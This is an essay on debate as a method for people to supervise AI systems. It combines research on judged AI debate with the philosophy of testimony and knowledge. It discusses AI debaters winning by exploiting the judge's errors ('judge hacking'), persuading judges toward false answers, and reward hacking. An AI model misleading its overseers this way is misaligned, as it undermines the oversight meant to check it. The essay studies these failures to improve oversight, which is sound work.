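# Whether the Judge of a Debate Can Know the Answer

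## What a judged debate is, and what it means to know its answer

In a judged debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question and a judge decides between them. Criminal trials and school debating contests work roughly this way. Since 2018, researchers have studied debate as a way for people to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems that know more than their supervisors. In that setting, the debaters are usually AI systems, and the judge is a person or a weaker AI system. The judge needs the debaters because they know more than she does, but for the same reason they may be able to mislead her. So even when her verdict is correct, she may not know the answer.

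### The procedure

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the simplest version of debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning. The paper suggests instructing the judge to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing".

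During training, an AI system plays the game many times against a copy of itself, and the training process uses the reward to adjust it towards whatever wins. After training, a user can ask a question and take the opening answer without holding a debate. Many experiments, however, have skipped the training and either prompted existing models to argue or hired human debaters.

Later researchers have altered almost every step. In the 2018 version, the debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, so that nobody has to lie. Experimenters usually assign one correct and one incorrect answer to measure how often the judge picks the correct one. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must take the opposite side.

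Debaters can take turns, or both can write at once without seeing each other's current speech. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous speeches because earlier work had suggested that taking turns favours whoever speaks second. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the two arrangements and found no significant difference.

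Judges have more or less to do, depending on the design. Some only read the finished transcript. In what Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call interactive debate, the judge may comment or ask questions after each round. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the judge a still larger part. Their judges stated a probability for each answer at the start and again on every turn, and decided for themselves when to stop. If *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue, the judge's score is

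log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*.

A judge who stops at once with 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.32, compared with about −2.32 for 80% on the wrong answer. Over many debates, judges do best by reporting their real confidence and stopping when they would learn too little from another round to make up for its penalty. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer.

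Debaters may also offer evidence that the judge need not take on trust. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not, and a program marked any quotation that matched the text word for word. The mark confirmed that the quotation was accurate, but the debaters' claims about what it meant for the question were still testimony.

A more recent variant uses one proposed answer instead of two rival ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one copy of a model solve a mathematics problem while another copy, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the critic assesses the proposed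 answer and need not argue against it, so its role is closer to a checker's than an advocate's.

### Supervising answers that people cannot check

The 2018 proposal starts from a limit on how people can teach machines. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can recognise success at other tasks without being able to produce it. Few people could work the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Training on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method starts to go wrong when answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. Michael and colleagues point out that if human raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings produces models that merely sound truthful.

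Irving and colleagues proposed letting a second AI system point out the flaws. But an alleged flaw may not be real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, the second needs a chance to answer that reply, and so on, which leads to a debate.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, yet she can weigh the point once somebody raises it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, hope debate will work largely because people can follow arguments they could not have come up with themselves. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the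 proposal, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

The holiday debate is also short, and it leaves out the price of flights, the season and the beaches. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments as a branching tree that is far too large for any person to read. One debate follows a single path through it. They use the board game Go to explain why a single path might be enough. A beginner cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but she can watch two copies of the program play the game out from that move and then count the score. If both copies are strong and both play to win, the result is evidence about the move.

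All this rests on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a false answer has to fit every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs only one that does not fit. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI tried this informally with a photograph that two human debaters could see and the judge could not. In a typical exchange, the honest debater says a certain spot is a cat's green eye. The other debater, who has to defend "dog", calls it a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle around the spot, and the liar now needs a second lie to protect the first. If the claim holds generally, honesty is the winning strategy, and training a system to win also trains it to tell the truth. The researchers supported the claim with a theorem about perfect players and a mechanical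 judge, but they said plainly that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

The weak point seems to lie in the word "refute", and Irving and colleagues put it there too. A refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one.

A judge who already believes the false answer may dismiss the argument against it. A judge may also remain persuaded by a point after the opponent has shown that a neighbouring point is misleading. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier that would correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the errors of judges below it. They offer the threshold only as an intuition. Researchers now call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

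### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters need a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. The judge sees the same two answers but talks only to a consultant, who argues for one of them and answers the judge's questions. The experimenters picked the consultant's side at random, so the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. They also doubled the consultant's length limits, which gave the judge as much argument and quotation per round as a debate would.

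The random assignment keeps the starting odds at 50/50, as in a debate. It also makes consultancy a deliberately bad case of learning from human feedback, because the adviser knows the truth and often argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday chatbot use is similar, in that one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But nobody instructs an ordinary chatbot to defend a falsehood half the time, which is why Kenton, Siegel and colleagues think consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat.

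*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. In tests by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, the adviser chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so a judge who always agreed would have been right just as often. A judge who answers alone is a more demanding comparison, because debate may beat an adviser who is wrong half the time by design and still add nothing to what the judge could work out unaided.

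### Three ways to reach the right verdict

Suppose a town council has to decide on a design for a footbridge. It appoints a lay judge and hires two engineers, one to argue that the design is safe and the other to argue that it is unsafe. The judge picks "unsafe", and she is right, because the bridge would fail under a dense crowd.

The judge may have seen the flaw in the design herself. The drawings show a deck of 120 square metres and a rated load of 40 tonnes, and both engineers accept that a packed crowd weighs about half a tonne per square metre. She multiplies, gets 60 tonnes, and asks the engineer defending the design what will carry the other 20, but receives no answer. She has verified the decisive step but not everything it depends on, because she took the weight of a crowd from the two engineers, who agree on little else.

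She may instead have relied on the procedure. Suppose the dispute concerns metal fatigue and she cannot follow it. She still knows that the engineers are about equally able, that both had the full drawings, and that each earns a fee only by winning. She also knows that the council compared many earlier hearings with later load tests and found the verdicts nearly always right. When the main objection to the design goes unanswered, she infers that no good answer exists. She has learned nothing about steel, so her grounds for the verdict are as good as her reasons for thinking that such hearings expose mistakes.

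The remaining possibility is that the better speaker swayed her. The engineer who attacked the design was fluent and at ease with the technical terms, while the other mumbled. If they had drawn each other's sides, she would have approved the bridge.

All three verdicts are correct, and they may feel alike to the judge. People swayed by a confident manner seldom realize it, because they think they have understood something. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. People judged debates about detective stories in which one side used a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, and only 30% could afterwards identify that side. This doesn't quite show that they mistook the device's effect for insight, but people find it hard to discount an influence they haven't noticed.

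Philosophers separate these cases by distinguishing between true belief, justified belief and knowledge. A true belief may be just a guess. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who flips a coin and becomes confident, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he didn't know it would. The entry also includes a case from Plato, closer to the bridge case, in which a lawyer's sophistry leads a jury to a belief that happens to be true but isn't knowledge. The judge who was swayed by the better speaker is in the same position as that jury.

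A justified belief is one that a person holds for good reasons. A person can have good reasons for a false belief, or for one that is true only by luck. Suppose the fatigue objection was mistaken, the engineer defending the design failed to see why, and the bridge is unsafe because of its foundations, which nobody mentioned. The judge who trusted the procedure then believes correctly, and for good reasons, that the bridge is unsafe, but those reasons have nothing to do with why it is unsafe. Knowledge has to exclude this kind of luck, and theories differ on how. Of the three routes, seeing the flaw is the easiest to count as knowledge. It is much harder to settle whether trust in a procedure can amount to knowledge, and under what conditions.

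Designers of debates disagree about how much the judge should take on trust. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, asks the judge to settle on an answer only when she has fully satisfactory reasons for it. If one debater argued far better but left her questions unanswered, she should stay at 50/50. Bowman accepts that the method therefore fails wherever the simplest argument for the truth is too complex for any human judge. The 2018 proposal is aimed at exactly those questions, so its judge has to take more on trust. The beginner at the Go board can count the score herself, but she can only infer from the players' strength that this game is representative of all the games nobody played.

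### What accuracy leaves open

Experiments on debate mostly report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. Three judges could each decide a hundred disputes about bridges and get 80 right for different reasons. The first sees the decisive flaw in 60 cases and guesses in the other 40, getting half of those right. The second understands none of the engineering but relies on a procedure in which the correct side wins four times out of five. The third always sides with the better speaker, who happened to be right in 80 of these cases.

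Although the two judges have identical scores, the council can use their verdicts differently. If the judge who sees flaws can say which 60 cases she saw through, the council can act on those and reopen the rest. The judge who relies on the procedure has the same moderately good reason in every case and cannot tell which of her verdicts are wrong. If the better speaker were on the wrong side in 80 cases out of a hundred, she would follow the speaker and get only 20 verdicts right, while the 60 verdicts her colleague reached by seeing the flaw would still be correct.

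Measuring a judge's accuracy also requires an answer key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used mathematics problems because a program could check the final answers. They note that anyone who had such a key for the real task would train on it directly instead of using a judge. Debate is meant for questions that have no key, so anyone who uses it has to assume that judges who did well on checkable questions will also do well on uncheckable ones. How safe that assumption is depends on how the judges reached their verdicts.

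## Philosophical arguments: learning from advocates one cannot check

### Plato's jurors

Plato asked in the fourth century BC whether a judge can learn the truth from advocates. In the *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1921), the young mathematician Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is true opinion. Socrates replies that lawyers and orators prove otherwise, because they persuade people by "not teaching them, but making them have whatever opinion they like". Speakers in Athenian courts had to finish before a water-clock ran out, and Socrates doubts that anyone could teach jurors in so short a time what happened in a robbery they did not see. But a speaker can persuade them, sometimes of the truth. Jurors who convict the right man on hearsay have a true opinion about something only an eyewitness could know, so they have judged correctly without knowing it.

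In the *Gorgias*, another of Plato's dialogues, Socrates reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says that believing something must differ from having learnt it, because only beliefs can be false. But a teacher of arithmetic also persuades her pupils, so he infers that some persuasion gives knowledge and some gives only belief. Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, agrees that speeches in court give only belief, and it doesn't bother him. He boasts that he has often persuaded sick people to accept treatment after his brother, a doctor, had failed. Those patients came to believe, correctly, that they should take the medicine, but Gorgias could presumably have talked them out of it too.

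The argument in the *Theaetetus* depends on four claims: the jurors' verdict is true, the speakers had time to persuade the jurors but not to teach them, only an eyewitness could know what happened, and no juror saw the robbery. *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c* (Nawar, 2013) explains why Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, found the passage paradoxical. If the jurors lack knowledge because the trial was short, a longer trial might supply it, but if only eyewitnesses can know, the length of the trial makes no difference.

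The standard objection is to the requirement that a person must have seen an event to know what happened. People know their own dates of birth because somebody told them, and they know most of history in the same way. Longworth (2015), in *Learning from Theaetetus*, considers what would follow if each fact could be known in only one way, such as a robbery by sight and a theorem by proof. Nobody could learn anything from testimony, because being told is neither seeing nor proving. A juror could not even know that the witness knows a particular suspect is guilty. If she did, she could infer that the suspect is guilty, since whatever is known is true, and she would know this without having seen the crime. Longworth rejects the requirement for these reasons and doubts that Plato held it.

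Nawar defends a narrower version of the argument, in which Socrates claims only that *some* things can be known only by seeing them. On this reading, the jurors lack knowledge because they were passive. To know something, a person must get it right through her own ability. If a hypnotist makes a man believe that the solar system has fifteen planets, the man believes it because of the hypnotist's skill, not his own, and this would still be true if the hypnotist had happened to pick the right number. Athenian jurors sat in their hundreds through long speeches and could not question the speakers or discuss the case among themselves.

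That leaves more room for the judge of a modern debate, who hears each side answer the other and in some designs can question both. But asking questions doesn't by itself make her verdict her own achievement. The footbridge judge who asked what would carry the missing 20 tonnes was using her own arithmetic. Another judge might ask an equally good question and then believe whichever engineer answered more confidently.

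Burnyeat later suggested that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding. In the version Longworth reports, a pupil can learn from her teacher that certain propositions prove a theorem, and know this in the ordinary sense, but she has to see for herself how they prove it. If that is right, a judge who trusts the procedure may know that the bridge is unsafe without understanding why. The council could reject the design based on that knowledge, but it would need someone with more understanding to fix the design.

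### Taking an advocate's word

Philosophers who accept that testimony can give knowledge disagree about whether the hearer needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. Reductionists say she does. Others hold that she may believe what she is told unless she has reason not to. Tyler Burge defends a principle of this kind, and he does not think it rests on experience of how often speakers are right.

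This dispute is of little help to a judge. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that when two speakers contradict each other, the hearer cannot be entitled to believe both, so a default in favour of belief cannot help her choose between them. She has to choose based on what she finds out about the speakers. Goldman imagines a parked driver with his eyes shut while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

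An engineer assigned to argue that a bridge is safe would say so whatever the drawings showed, so his saying it is no evidence that the bridge is safe. His smaller claims can be evidence, because his opponent has the same drawings and a motive to expose him if he misreports, for example, the thickness of a girder. The judge's reason to believe him about the girder is therefore mainly that his opponent hasn't objected, and that reason is only as good as the opponent's ability to catch a false claim.

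It is also unclear whether an AI debater's output counts as testimony. Most definitions require a speaker who intends to communicate something, and Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that present systems have no such intentions. He proposes treating them as if they were human testifiers and then checking where the comparison holds. He credits the philosopher Rico Hauswald with observing that a person choosing between two conflicting AI systems faces almost the same problem as a layperson choosing between two experts. If testimony just means claims accepted without checking, the question matters little in practice to a judge, who has to decide what to accept either way.

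### The footbridge under three accounts of knowledge

For a long time, philosophers commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples. In one of them, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself then gets the job, and he too happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reasons for it, but hardly anyone would say he knew it. An early repair required that the reasoning not rely on a falsehood, as Smith's did when he assumed that Jones would be hired.

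The simplest version of reliabilism, which owes much to Goldman's earlier work, holds that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer need not know that the process is reliable. A small child with good eyesight knows there is a cat on the wall without having any views about eyesight.

Other philosophers, including Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, have proposed a safety condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Suppose a clock stopped at noon yesterday and a woman happens to look at it at noon today. She gets the time right, but if she had looked five minutes later, she would have got it wrong.

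The three accounts agree about many cases but differ on the judge who could not follow the dispute about metal fatigue and trusted the procedure. Because an objection went unanswered, she concluded that the bridge is unsafe, and it is. Whether she knows this depends on what happened out of her sight.

| What happened | No false step in her reasoning | Reliable process | Safe belief |
|---|---|---|---|
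| The objection was sound, and no reply could have rescued the design or fooled her | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| The objection was mistaken, the defending engineer missed the answer, and the foundations happened to be bad | Does not know | Knows | Does not know |
| The objection was sound, but the defending engineer overlooked a false reply that would have convinced her | Knows | Knows | Does not know |

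The case of the bad foundations is a Gettier case, and simple reliabilism gets it wrong. Hearings like this one nearly always end in a true verdict, and this one did, so the theory implies that the judge has knowledge even though the fault she believed in wasn't there. Reliabilists usually respond by adding a condition that rules out beliefs that are true by luck.

The case of the overlooked reply seems to me more instructive for debate, because everything the judge believed was true, yet she would still have approved a dangerous bridge if the engineer had thought of the misleading reply. This kind of luck is easier to detect with AI debaters. A model that writes with some randomness may find the misleading reply on one run and miss it on the next, so an overseer could hold the same debate twenty times and see whether the verdict changes. But a judge with a fixed bias could still reach the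 same wrong verdict every time.

Reliabilism has another difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind any verdict belongs to many types, which may differ in reliability. Imagine that the council checked 200 hearings against later load tests and found 190 verdicts correct, or 95%. Twenty of those hearings were about metal fatigue, and only 12 of their verdicts were correct, or 60%. The process behind the judge's new verdict is 95% reliable if its type is "believing the winner of a hearing", and 60% reliable if its type is "believing the winner of a hearing about fatigue". The narrower type looks more relevant to this bridge, but one can keep narrowing until the type contains a single hearing, and then the process is either 100% reliable or 0%.

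Even a coin toss that happens to pick the true theorem gives a safe belief under a literal reading of the safety condition, because a true theorem could not have been false. Defenders of the condition therefore ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief in any answer to the question. The table uses this wider reading, under which the judge who follows the better speaker also fails, since the engineers might easily have drawn each other's sides.

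On the reliabilist and safety accounts, a judge can know something without being able to tell that she knows it. In all three hearings, she sees an objection that gets no good reply. The council has to decide how much weight to give her verdict, so she or someone else must be able to give it a reason to trust that verdict.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

John Hardwig held that a layperson can get knowledge from an expert but that her trust is blind. Goldman, replying to Hardwig, thinks she can sometimes have reasons to trust the expert. He considers a novice who faces two experts who disagree, and who has no opinions about their subject that she is willing to rely on. She can check some of their statements, which he calls exoteric. She cannot tell whether the rest, which he calls esoteric, are true. Esoteric statements usually make up much of an expert's case. Even if she grants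 an expert's premises, she will have trouble judging how strongly they support the expert's conclusion.

He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

An argument can help the novice in two ways. If she is justified in accepting its premises and sees that they support the conclusion, she has what Goldman calls direct justification. The footbridge judge had something close to this when she multiplied the area of the deck by the weight of a crowd. Indirect justification comes from watching the experts perform. Suppose expert A rebuts every piece of evidence that expert B offers, but B never rebuts A's. The novice cannot assess the rebuttals, but she can still suppose that A's greater knowledge best explains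 the pattern, and infer that A is probably right about the bridge.

Goldman doesn't claim much for this route. He accepts that speed and fluency may reflect coaching, and cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide wherever people pay well for it, as in adversarial courts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more critical. He argues that ready rebuttals show that someone has studied the issue and can argue, which is also true of a well-briefed industry lobbyist. He expects a prepared debater to outperform a real expert every time unless the expert can debate too, and suspects that public disputes about climate change persist partly because both sides seem to have good replies.

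### When the debaters are equals, or copies of one model

A fair debate removes most of the differences that Goldman's novice looks for. Organisers try to match the debaters in skill and give them the same materials. If both are copies of one AI model, they know the same things, so the judge cannot pick out a better expert by watching them.

Direct justification still works, because when the judge has checked a step herself, her reason for accepting it doesn't depend on who pointed it out. Indirect justification needs a different argument. The judge can no longer argue that one debater did better because he knows more, but she might argue that, since the debaters are equally good, the one who did better probably had the better case. In one way this inference is stronger, because it doesn't confuse knowledge with polish. It assumes that being right helps a debater win, which is what Irving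 and colleagues originally claimed about debate.

How much the judge learns depends on how differently the two sides behave. Suppose debaters on the wrong side leave an important objection unanswered in 40% of debates, and debaters on the right side in 10%. A judge who began at 50/50 and sees one side fail to answer should then be 80% confident in the other. But a model trained to win will soon learn to always give some reply. If each side then leaves an objection unanswered in 1% of debates, the judge learns nothing from a missing answer and must again judge the quality of replies she cannot follow. We would expect training to remove Goldman's pattern, in which one expert always has a rebuttal and the other never does.

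Agreement among experts is open to a different problem, and Goldman treats it with some simple probability theory. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the fact that two experts each believe it. On learning that both do, the novice should multiply her odds on *H* by

[P(*X* | *H*) ÷ P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) ÷ P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)].

The left-hand ratio measures how strongly the first expert's belief alone supports *H*, and the right-hand ratio measures how much the second expert's agreement adds. Suppose each expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The first expert's belief then takes the novice from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. If the second expert reached the same view independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first does, he would have agreed whether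 *H* was true or false, so the right-hand ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%. A disciple who agrees only 40% of the time also adds nothing, unless he agrees more often when the first expert is right.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle holds in general and thinks Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. But when the right-hand ratio is 1, the arithmetic gives no extra support. Copies of a model are close to that case. Asking the same model a hundred times can expose random errors, but an error that comes from its training will appear in all hundred answers.

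If the debaters are copies of each other, the judge has less reason to trust the points on which they agree, which she would otherwise rely on heavily. The footbridge judge took the weight of a crowd from two hostile engineers, each of whom had every reason to correct the other's mistakes. Two copies that had picked up the same wrong figure would both let it pass, and she would get the wrong answer despite calculating correctly. Debaters from different developers would presumably share fewer mistakes, but it is difficult to tell how many they still share. Levy makes a similar point about scientists, who constantly have to depend on one another. An outsider needs a good deal of expertise to tell when they do so too much.

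Credentials and appraisals are less useful for choosing between debaters, because two copies of a model have identical test scores. A judge may learn from good scores that both are competent, but not which of them is right.

The same goes for bias. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A novice who knows who funded each study can take this into account. In a debate, both sides are rewarded for winning, so she should discount their claims equally. Bias can still be informative when a debater concedes a point, because conceding goes against his interest in winning. But a debater trained on enough verdicts may learn that small concessions make judges trust him on large matters.

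Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that she can check some of an expert's past answers without knowing the subject, because many statements are esoteric only for a time. In 2000 an ordinary person could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Somebody whose predictions keep coming true must have some way of knowing that other people lack.

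When an experimenter assigns the sides at random, each debater defends the truth half the time, however much he knows, so his record of being on the right side is no evidence of his expertise. The useful record is how often the procedure's winning answer later turned out to be true. This record takes longer to build than the ones Goldman has in mind. He notes that a doctor who picks the right drug out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. A judge choosing between two answers, however, will guess correctly half the time, and would get ten verdicts in a row right by luck about once in a thousand tries.

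So the evidence that still works for evenly matched debaters is mostly about the hearing as a whole, and the judge usually gets it second-hand. She trusts the hearings because the council told her about its load tests. Levy would say that such criteria always work this way, by letting people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, and that they lead to good choices only if the original trust was well placed. He concludes that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice's problem and work on making trust better founded. A council could do this by letting outsiders inspect its load tests.

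### Should a judge ignore persuasive arguments?

A more radical sceptic would tell the judge not to listen. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay that the blogger Scott Alexander first posted in 2013, defends a form of this advice. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds. He stopped after reading other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and since their theories contradicted one another, most of them had to be wrong. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would go along with the professors.

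Alexander argues that if false arguments in some field convince a reader as often as true ones do, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and the reader should keep their original opinion. He applies this only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most others. He also acknowledges that people who never learn to disregard arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are also the ones who notice when something everybody believes is wrong.

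The story is awkward for debate because Alexander was reading a debate. Each side answered the other at length, and he agreed with whoever had written last. The advice to keep one's original opinion is also less useful to a judge than to a reader of history books. Alexander could fall back on the professors' view, but a judge who starts at 50/50 on a question nobody has settled can only stay there, which amounts to declining to give a verdict.

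The usual reply is that false arguments, even if they sound as good as true ones on their own, should survive attack less often, as Irving and colleagues argued. The judge then needs only to notice, somewhat more often than not, when an attack has succeeded. Alexander's argument doesn't rule this out, since his conclusion depends on the two rates being equal. But a slight difference would help the judge only a little. If true answers seem to her to survive attack 1.2 times as often as false ones, one debate raises her confidence in a surviving answer from 50% to about 55%, which few people would call knowledge.

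*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) models how such a filter can fail. Two debaters disagree about a few propositions. Three propositions, for example, have eight possible combinations of true and false, one of which is correct. Each argument has the form "*p*, therefore *q*" and rules out every combination in which *p* is true and *q* is false, which is two of the eight in this example. A debater whose position is ruled out moves to the nearest remaining combination. If the debaters accept only arguments that don't rule out the correct combination, long and aggressive debate brings them closer to it. If they sometimes accept a bad argument, it can rule out the correct combination, and further argument may then lead them away from it. In that case, less argumentative strategies do better in long debates.

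The model has no judge, and its debaters want to hold true beliefs as well as to avoid changing their minds, so it differs from a contest over a prize. Mistakes in the model are also permanent, whereas a real opponent can reopen a point. Still, it fits what seems to have happened to Alexander, for whom more rounds only meant more changes of mind. Errors also add up quickly. If a judge wrongly accepts one step in twenty, and her mistakes are independent, she has only a 36% chance of getting through twenty steps without one. Only experiments can settle how well opposition filters arguments for actual judges.

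### Highly persuasive AI

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, predicts that AI will far surpass people at persuasion within our lifetimes. It also argues that AI may well not be reliably truthful, given the difficulties of training. If both happen, the paper argues, people lose some of their warrant for any belief they formed by following an argument.

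Philosophers call this kind of loss undercutting defeat. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, its looking red is no longer a reason to think it is red, though you haven't learned that it is some other colour. Similarly, a judge may find an argument compelling and then learn that its source could have made the opposite conclusion just as compelling. The argument may still be good, but her finding it compelling is no longer a reason to believe it.

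This threatens more than the judge who goes by performance. A persuader can also produce the feeling of having grasped an argument, so a judge led through a specious proof may be as sure that she saw the point as one led through a sound proof. I doubt that the threat reaches every step. However eloquent the persuader is, she can check on a calculator that 120 times a half is 60. The threat is more serious for steps where she can rely only on her sense that the argument is coherent. An equally powerful opponent might help by showing her how she was misled, but he might also make the opposite case equally compelling, leaving her as unable to decide as Alexander was with Velikovsky.

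In the draft paper *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna argues that the fear of superhuman persuasion is overdone. He reviews experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models were roughly as persuasive as people. In one of them, GPT-4 did significantly better than human debaters, but only when the researchers gave it basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. He also argues that people are naturally on guard against being misled, which may limit how far anyone can persuade them. The experiments used models that are now several generations old, so his comparison with human persuaders may well be out of date. His argument about a limit doesn't depend on the experiments, but nobody has shown where the limit is.

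McKenna's own worry is that a few companies could come to produce most of the reasons people hear on public questions. This worry applies even if each reason is sound and no more persuasive than a person's would be. Judged debate could reproduce the problem on a small scale. When one developer's model argues both sides, the judge hears only the considerations that the model can and will raise. An objection that its training has taught it to avoid will be missing from both cases, and she will have no way of noticing.

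## The charge of knowledge laundering: verdicts with more authority than their grounds

A judge who hears a debate knows how close it seemed to her, but the people who later rely on her verdict often don't. Suppose the judge of the footbridge hearing leaned only slightly towards "unsafe", and a clerk entered "unsafe, decided by debate" in the council's register. A year later, an engineer planning a cycle route reads the entry. He trusts the council's hearings because of their reputation, so he treats the matter as settled and plans a detour.

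The charge of knowledge laundering is that debate turns persuasion into a verdict with more authority than its grounds support. The phrase isn't an established term in research on debate, but the charge can be set out as an argument:

1. In training, developers select debaters for winning, which may differ from being right.
2. In the debate, the judge picks the side she finds more convincing.
3. In the record, someone enters her choice as the answer to the question.
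4. In later use, people see the answer and know the procedure's good name, but they don't see how doubtful the verdict was.
5. They therefore trust the answer more than the debate gave anyone reason to.

The premises about training and the debate explain only why a verdict might be wrong. A weather forecast might be wrong too, but a forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain isn't laundering knowledge, because the announcement includes the uncertainty. A verdict gains more authority than its grounds support when it is recorded without its uncertainty. This can happen to a true verdict as easily as to a false one, even if everyone involved is honest.

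How well the charge's premises hold depends on the design of the debate. The judge who multiplied the area of the deck by the weight of a crowd did more than pick the convincing side. Michael and colleagues had their judges state probabilities, so a record of the verdicts could have included how sure the judges were. The 2018 proposal is more open to the charge, because someone who takes the trained system's opening answer has no record of any doubt and knows only that the system learned by debating.

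Bailey (2025) raises a similar worry about everyday products in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, arguing that many readers take an AI system's fluency as a sign of truth, especially when its answer appears inside a search engine or document editor they already trust.

### Claims that cross a trusted interface

The closest formal treatment of the charge, *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), concerns software agents, programs in which a language model calls tools, such as databases, and bases its next step on what they return. Some of these tools are themselves language models. In one example, an agent queries a tool for a diagnosis and receives "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin", a hypothesis with a confidence of 0.65. The program stores the reply as an observation, as it would a sensor reading, and may then assert it without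 qualification.

Romanchuk and Bondar define the warrant of a claim *P* as a pair,

warrant(*P*) = ⟨*O*, *I*⟩,

where *O* is the set of observations that support *P* and *I* is the set of inference rules that lead from them to *P*. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. Semantic laundering occurs when a claim with weak warrant passes through some boundary and the system treats it as strongly warranted on the other side, although no step in between added an observation or a rule. More coherent argument adds no warrant on this definition, and neither does a more capable model.

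Romanchuk and Bondar also offer a theorem they call inevitable self-licensing. It assumes that a system treats its own claims and its tools' replies as interchangeable, accepts every reply as an observation, and lets claims from language models affect what it may assert. In such a system, one model can pass a claim to a second model through a tool. The system then stores the second model's reply as an observation and uses it to decide how firmly to assert the first model's claim. Romanchuk and Bondar call this circular, because one model-generated claim has raised the standing of another. They accept that the result depends on their assumptions. A system could avoid it by labelling each tool according to whether it observes, computes or generates text, and by refusing to count generated text as an observation.

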